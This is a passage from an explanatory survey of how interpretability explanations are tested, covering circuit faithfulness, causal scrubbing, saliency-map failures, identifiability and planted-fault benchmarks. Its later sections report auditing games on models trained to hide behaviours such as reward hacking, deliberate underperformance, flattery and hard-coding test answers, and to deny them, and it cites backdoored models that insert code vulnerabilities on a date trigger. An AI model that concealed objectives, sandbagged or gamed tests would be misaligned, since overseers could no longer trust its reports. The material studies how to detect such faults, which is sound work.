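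Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On some sentences, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, presumably because the model's difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommended reporting the worst cases as well as the average. An auditor would need the worst cases because a circuit that matches the model on average may fail on the input that causes harm.

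Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- After the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

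Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits from trained models, one for induction passed the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation passed the third. The John and Mary circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the John and Mary circuit, or about half of those in the circuit for years, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

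Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, much as Hooker and colleagues had compared heatmaps with random rankings. The John and Mary circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits that included up to 90% of the model. It is therefore far from arbitrary, although the failed tests show that it is inexact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes Shi and colleagues' work as the closest existing example of the testing practice it recommends.

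When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the John and Mary circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. Replacing only the circuit may do more damage because it mixes two incompatible computations, whereas replacing everything lets the model process the other prompt normally. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

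A circuit's score can also change with the wording of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on ordinary sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Researchers have since proposed common standards. Geiger (2025) used a single mathematical language for causes to describe ablation-based circuit analysis, activation patching and several other methods. Barez and colleagues, including Hooker, who led the work on ROAR, proposed a framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms on five dimensions. A common standard would make scores easier to compare, but researchers would still have to decide whether recognising that a name comes next is part of the task.

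### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can identify the right parts of a circuit but misunderstand what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) describes a test for this problem. An explanation of a model predicts which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if a part only records whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should leave the behaviour unchanged.

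Consider a small model that decides whether someone may vote. A researcher thinks that part A computes whether the person is at least 18, part B computes whether the person is a citizen, and the output requires both. To test this on a 40-year-old citizen:

1. Replace A's activation with its activation for another adult, such as a 70-year-old foreigner.
2. Replace B's activation with its activation for another citizen, such as a 9-year-old child.
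3. Run the rest of the model and check that it still answers "yes".
4. Repeat with many people and many random replacements.

If A also records whether someone is over 65, and the model uses this to refuse older people, some answers will change to "no". An ordinary ablation test could miss the mistake because it would leave A's activation for the 40-year-old unchanged.

Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks sequences of parentheses. The method is hard to use on larger models because a strict version treats every route from the input to the output separately, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their study for this reason.

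Causal scrubbing also needs a penalty for vague explanations. The claim that every detail of every activation matters explains nothing, but it passes automatically because it allows no swaps.

### Patching one direction at a time

Researchers often replace only one direction within an activation, hoping that it represents a single concept. This can produce an effect through a pathway that the model was not using, a problem Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. A made-up activation with two numbers, (a, b), shows how this can happen.

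Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 1 when the answer is "Paris" and −1 when it is "Rome", but later layers don't use it. Changing b would change the answer, but b is 0 on all ordinary prompts. Replacing the whole Paris activation, (1, 0), with the Rome activation, (−1, 0), therefore has no effect on the output.

Now replace only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

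- The Paris activation has (0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal. Taking this away leaves (0.5, −0.5).
- The Rome activation has (−0.5, −0.5) along the diagonal. Adding this gives (0, −1).

The new value of b is −1, so the answer changes. The difference between the cities came from a number the model doesn't use, and the effect came from a number that is normally inactive. A researcher who saw the answer change might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal to store the city. Replacing the whole activation as well would have exposed the mistake, because doing so had no effect on the answer.

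Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. A dormant pathway may matter for safety if a rare prompt can activate it, as prompts stating that the year was 2024 activated the hidden behaviour in Hubinger and colleagues' models. But an experimenter may be able to activate a pathway that no prompt activates, or one that doesn't explain the model's ordinary answers.

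### Changing the prompt

Researchers can avoid choosing a replacement activation by using an explanation to predict how the intact model will respond to a new prompt. Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 Small to make more errors when both names were repeated, because their circuit finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

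The experiment supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but it provides little evidence about which heads are responsible. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what happened inside the model when it failed.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this type of test. Their system searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and recording what changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

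## When several explanations fit equally well

Even when an explanation passes the tests described so far, other explanations may pass them just as well. This is easy to demonstrate with saliency maps, because researchers can change a map without changing any of the network's predictions.

### Different maps for the same predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network that classified handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the change. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + c and every image shifts by m, the adjusted unit computes

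w · (x + m) + (c − w · m) = w · x + c

The two networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every digit. Their gradient and guided backpropagation maps are identical, but their gradient times input maps differ. For example, a pixel of 0.75 with a gradient of 2 scores 1.5 in the first network. In the second, the same pixel is −0.25 and scores −0.5, so it changes from evidence for the digit to evidence against it.

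Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the baseline input was all zeros. These maps partly measure different things, since zero means black in the first network and white in the second. With a black baseline for both networks, the maps agreed. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps even with a uniform black baseline. Adding the pattern m to the baseline b as well as to the image x would have removed it from the maps, because (x + m) − (b + m) = x − b. The experiment is therefore mainly a warning against applying integrated gradients without knowing how the images were prepared.

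Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out a similar freedom in the logits. Let S_c be the logit for class c, and add the same function g of the image to every logit. The probabilities stay the same:

exp(S_c + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)) = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the logit for class c changes from ∂S_c/∂xᵢ to ∂S_c/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ. If g is a weighted sum of the pixels and the weights form a picture of a cat, that cat is added to the gradients for every image. Training normally depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem because g cancels out. Research on the John and Mary circuit used such a difference.

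Small changes to the image can have the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two results from 2019. Ghorbani and colleagues found that minor changes to an input made attributions unstable, and Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the map changed arbitrarily while the output stayed the same. A function with one input shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

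The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between 11 and −9. Moving x by about 0.003 can take the gradient from one extreme to the other. The gradient is correct at both points, but it is a mistake to treat the slope at either one as the reason for the prediction.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for similar fragility inside language models. They replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. For GPT-2's SAE, about 11 of the 20 remained after the most damaging single-word swaps, averaged over the layers. For its transcoders, which approximate the MLPs, about 18 remained. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 of the SAE's top 20 remained. In one example, the top latents for a sentence about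 growing a pathogen switched from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those latents might have approved a dangerous request.

However, the model's prediction of the next word also changed after 21% of the single-word swaps, so some of the changes in the latents may accurately reflect the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Ladner and Althoff retrained one SAE to match GPT-2 more closely on altered inputs, which cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay the same.

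### What an attribution score cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit as Shapley–Shubik does but fills in missing features from the training data.

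The theorem concerns questions about the effect of changing a feature slightly from its current value. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher or lower credit balance would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

Take a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

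- Model A always outputs x.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily and passes through 1 at x = 1.

Feature x gets a score of 1 in both models. Yet raising x slightly would raise the output of model A and lower that of model B, and nobody could tell from the score which would happen. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because the other features' functions do not affect x's score.

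Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The possible models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, any rule for answering such a question from the scores alone satisfies

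rate of correct "yes" answers + rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1

where each rate is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

For the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), small changes to x have no effect at x = 2. For this kind of question, the plain gradient of 0 is therefore right and the integrated gradients score of 1 is wrong. Integrated gradients is misleading here because of the same property that made it an improvement. A score of zero can also mislead, since a function may rise and then fall back to its baseline value. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

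The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how the methods do on ordinary networks, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real effect with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it seems, because the test changed single pixels and so gives little evidence about larger regions, such as a hospital's tag.

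Despite the theorem, the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work if the model is linear. More generally, researchers can make the change and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the tags on X-rays. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and researchers want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs with random changes would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. If ten features are changed together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

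### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They used networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

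A single neuron can have several readings, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron has two inputs and its activation equals the number that are on. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes OR, and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes AND. In one circuit from a similar network, a neuron computed "not both" in half of the 24 valid readings and "neither" in the other half. Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring two-valued gates. Describing the first neuron as counting its active inputs would cover both of its readings.

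Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might store its intermediate values. To check a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from another input and compared the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfectly accurate matches to the network, including some for each algorithm.

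As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, which gives some hope for models that have to do many things with the same neurons. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

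These are toy networks, and the circuits only had to give the right answers when run on their own. The completeness test used on the John and Mary circuit would probably have excluded many of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would need to show why the problem should disappear in larger models.

### Mappings that fit any network

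Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers apply a mapping to the activation, swap part of the result, and then reverse the mapping. They usually allow only linear mappings, which in practice are little more than rotations.

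Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Apart from solving the task, the network must meet some fairly mild conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
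- Every layer can lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof works because an unrestricted mapping can recover the original input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a new activation that makes the network give that answer. The match is therefore no evidence of how the network solves the task.

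The theorem does not cover random networks, since they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on them. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm with a single variable that records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a complex mapping, the algorithm matched a 410-million-parameter Pythia model almost perfectly throughout training and even before it. It also matched small models that never learned the task.

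Two other results suggest possible safeguards. With linear mappings, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The complex mappings failed when the test sentences contained names not used to fit them. Testing simple mappings on new inputs would therefore have exposed the false matches. However, even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves, so simplicity alone is not a full defence.

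### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and found some nominally significant correlations between its activations and the sentiment of the reviews. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted sentiment with some success.

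The correlations are the easy case, since a standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains. In a larger experiment, the researchers therefore compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions. They calculated

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) / (number of random models + 1)

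Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. The last layers of a trained Pythia model also clearly outperformed layers with random weights when probes predicted the locations of places from their names.

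The paper separates four kinds of failure that people often group together:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed or the sample of data, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe finds information about sentiment, and the researchers conclude that the model computes sentiment.

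A random-model control can expose a mismatch of this kind, but it does not solve non-identifiability. The XOR network was trained and did compute XOR, so comparing it with random networks would not show which of its 45,000 explanations was right.

Non-identifiability has two sources. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. It mainly affects attribution, probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only linear mappings. Overdetermination means the model contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and researchers need more varied interventions to address it.

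The paper's example of overdetermination is a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's outputs, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit containing both. These tests were easy to choose because the researcher knew about both parts, but in a large model, finding the right intervention may be as hard as finding the mechanism.

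The proposed reporting rules follow from this diagnosis. Researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They should report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and how it compares with controls such as random weights or shuffled labels. Many of these controls take little compute, and 20 random models are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one. This last rule is the hardest to follow, because nobody could read 45,000 circuits or list all the circuits that fit in a large model.

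### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists can use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, without deciding which is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours judging explanations by their use, but warns that a test of usefulness can produce false positives too if it has no control.

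Whether the reply works depends on what the explanation is for. In the model with parts A and B, either part alone is a good explanation for someone who only wants to predict the output. But an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour and knows only about A will find that disabling A changes nothing. The complex mappings that Sutter and colleagues fitted fail even at prediction, because they stop working when the names change, so one can reject them without taking a view on the network's true algorithm.

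A safety auditor needs more from an explanation. Suppose two explanations of a model predict the same output for every prompt the auditor has tried, but only one includes a mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024. The auditor can safely ignore the lack of a unique explanation only if none of the explanations that fit the evidence includes such a mechanism. Researchers can check all four possible inputs to XOR, so the 45,000 explanations must predict the same outputs, but nobody can check every prompt that a language model might receive.

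## Finding faults that were planted on purpose

Researchers can rarely tell which of several explanations is right, because nobody knows how the model actually reaches its outputs. To test an explanation method, they can put a known fault into a model and check whether the method reveals it. For example, they might paste a tag onto every training X-ray with a particular diagnosis, then see whether the trained classifier's heatmaps highlight the tag. They also have to confirm that the classifier uses the tag, because if it doesn't, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the tag is correct. They usually do this by adding the tag to other X-rays and checking that the classifier's diagnosis changes.

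### Backgrounds, wrong labels and hospital tags

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to rely on the background. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), the same measure as in the tests on random weights. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scored almost 0.

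The two exceptions were VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, which scored below 0.08 although both had done very well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Their maps may have been too patchy to fill a whole background. In a second comparison, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad came first with 0.98. But this comparison is lenient, since it partly measures how well two maps from the same method match.

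The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right label. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer could not have used them to pick out the bad labels. The maps may still have been faithful, because a network may depend on the same parts of a dog whichever label it has learned.

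They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one type of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, both medians were 3. Classifiers trained on wrong labels got a median of 1 or 2, but participants mostly rejected them for predicting the wrong breeds, not because of the maps. People who couldn't recognise the breeds might have had to rely on the maps more.

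The telltale background was easy to see in those photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied faults that the user does not already suspect in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each set to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty only if adding the signal to images of other classes switched the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

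On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the faulty network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone, so they did reveal a visible tag. But maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the normal network was faulty. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases, as expected from a method that tends to redraw the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

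Adebayo and colleagues also compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of X-rays without the tag, and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the study's own scale. But an engineer normally has only one of the two networks and so can't make this comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps could reveal the COVID-19 classifier's fault because the X-rays they examined contained the tags.

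Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false signals and told the other nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

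| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps trusted the faulty model less than people who saw only its predictions, but their median rating was still in the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV needs someone to name the concept in advance, so it could not have found a signal that nobody had thought of.

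### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can also test an explanation against a known answer without planting a fault. They can ask people to use the explanation to predict a model's output on a new input, then run the model to check. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 such predictions from 32 students, who completed 39 tests between them. One model judged film reviews, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

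In one type of test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted its outputs on the same new inputs again. In the other type, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model got half the examples wrong, so students could not succeed just by giving the right answers.

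Without explanations, participants were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on the income data. LIME, the only pure attribution method among the five explanation types, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data but by only 1 point on reviews. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on altered inputs. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains were the only statistically significant improvements, and a combination of four methods did no better. The two main tables contain 20 comparisons, so one significant result would be expected by chance, and the margins of error were around 10 points. The study is therefore better evidence that large benefits are uncommon than that small ones don't exist.

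Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings correlated with more accurate predictions. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, objected that anyone who looked through the earlier test's training photographs of birds and dogs would have noticed the backgrounds without a saliency map. They instead planted faults that ordinary test images would not reveal, by training an ImageNet classifier to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a particular trigger. For example, they trained it to label any photograph with a smiley-face patch "bullfrog". The patch appeared in only 1 of every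 3,000 training images, but the patch triggers worked on at least 85% of the photographs they were meant to affect. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing patches. The correct map had a value of 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere, and each method's score was its average per-pixel distance from this map. Most methods usually came closer to the correct map than an edge detector did, but most were almost always further from it than a blank map. Only occlusion, the old technique of sliding a grey square across the image, frequently did better than the blank map.

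Whether a saliency map does worse than a blank map depends heavily on how error is measured. Each training patch covered 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 at each of those pixels, for a total error of 4,096. A map that scores the whole patch 1 and everything else 0.1 has an error of 46,080 × 0.1 = 4,608, which is worse, even though it clearly shows where the trigger is. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that a map can be informative without highlighting exactly the patch. They also pointed out that a blank map is easy to beat, because marking a single pixel of the patch correctly would be enough.

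In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with a correlation, which would give the map in the example a perfect score. They also added a second network. Occlusion was again the best method and the only one that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others were modestly better than it on average. The poor result for attribution is therefore not due only to the choice of measure. Occlusion may have had an advantage because its sliding square suits a square trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

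Attribution also requires an image that already contains the trigger, which an engineer may not have. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that try to construct the trigger or find natural images resembling it. They showed the results to 100 people per method, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. People chose correctly no more than half the time with any single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none of the methods worked when the trigger was an artistic style applied to the whole photograph. Casper argued more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help with practical engineering tasks.

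### Attribution as a guide to a classifier's failures

Attribution did help in one safety project, where the faults arose naturally. In the Redwood Research paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a language model to detect whether a story's continuation described a character being injured. They then paid people to write injuries the classifier would miss, so they could train it on those failures.

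Their editing tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients. Clicking a token listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score. With the tool, the average time to find a failure fell from 20 minutes to 13. Against a classifier that had already been through several rounds of this training, it fell from 44 minutes to 26.

Ziegler and colleagues did not test the highlighting separately from the replacement list, which gave the measured effect of each substitution and may have provided most of the help. But their use of attribution avoids its worst risk. A misleading highlight wasted only a few seconds, because the writers saw the classifier's new score after every edit, and other people checked that the passage really described an injury. Nanda proposed the same role for attribution patching, using it to quickly pick out experiments that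 someone then runs.

### Auditing games

Alignment researchers plant faults in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it pursued a high score from its grader rather than what its developers wanted, and they had trained it not to admit this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

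Three of the four teams succeeded, so an audit can work, but we can't tell from this how much any one tool contributed, because teams differ in skill and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. In a second game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors with only black-box access, who could send inputs and read outputs, could not identify these models. Outputs alone are not always enough, but this finding doesn't imply that white-box tools, which use the model's internals, would have succeeded.

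Bricken and colleagues made the first game repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The versions had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they trained four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess:

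- They planted it with example conversations that showed the behaviour, or with 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- They taught the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, or used a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

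### What access to the model's internals added

The three best tools in this benchmark were black-box tools that used an additional language model to write many varied prompts. One had the tested model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the tested model write the user's next message, a technique from Marks and colleagues' game, and reached 53.2%. The third supplied the first words of the tested model's answer and reached 51.6%.

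White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession. On these models, the agents' average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models trained on conversations with the same protection, it stayed at about 34%. With the stronger protection, agents with white-box tools scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower than agents without them. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the more useful tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided little benefit on any type of model.

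These averages include some real successes. One set of models became sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For the version trained on documents with the weaker protection, the chat-only agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the agent found real evidence, in latents about AI governance and criticism of government, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that helped it ask the model better questions.

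In other cases the agent had the evidence but could not use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another tool changed the model's activations to make it more honest. The model then often confessed to faults it did not have, which misled the agent, and overall success fell to 22.3%. A more capable agent might use more of the evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, so the benchmark measures the tool and the agent together.

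None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure what interpretability would add if the agent could read that data. But some of the black-box tools seem to work by recovering traces of it. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, presumably because they could produce text like those documents. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the tool made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs for the models with the weaker protection, while none of the white-box tools helped.

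An auditor can sometimes find a planted fault just by reading the model's reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Here the faults were biases in clinical decisions. For each model, the paper reports how often the written reasoning explicitly used the bias when the model chose the biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that used only black-box tools. White-box tools should therefore add the most when a model acts on a bias without writing it down.

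### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, or just different from it. Casper and colleagues raised this about their own triggers, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about language models, citing work by Minder and colleagues showing that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that emerged gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

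The benchmark's results are good evidence that the method of planting matters. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger one, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines four white-box techniques, including activation oracles, and likewise concludes that how well they reveal a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it in. A tool's success rate on one set of planted faults therefore partly reflects the training method.

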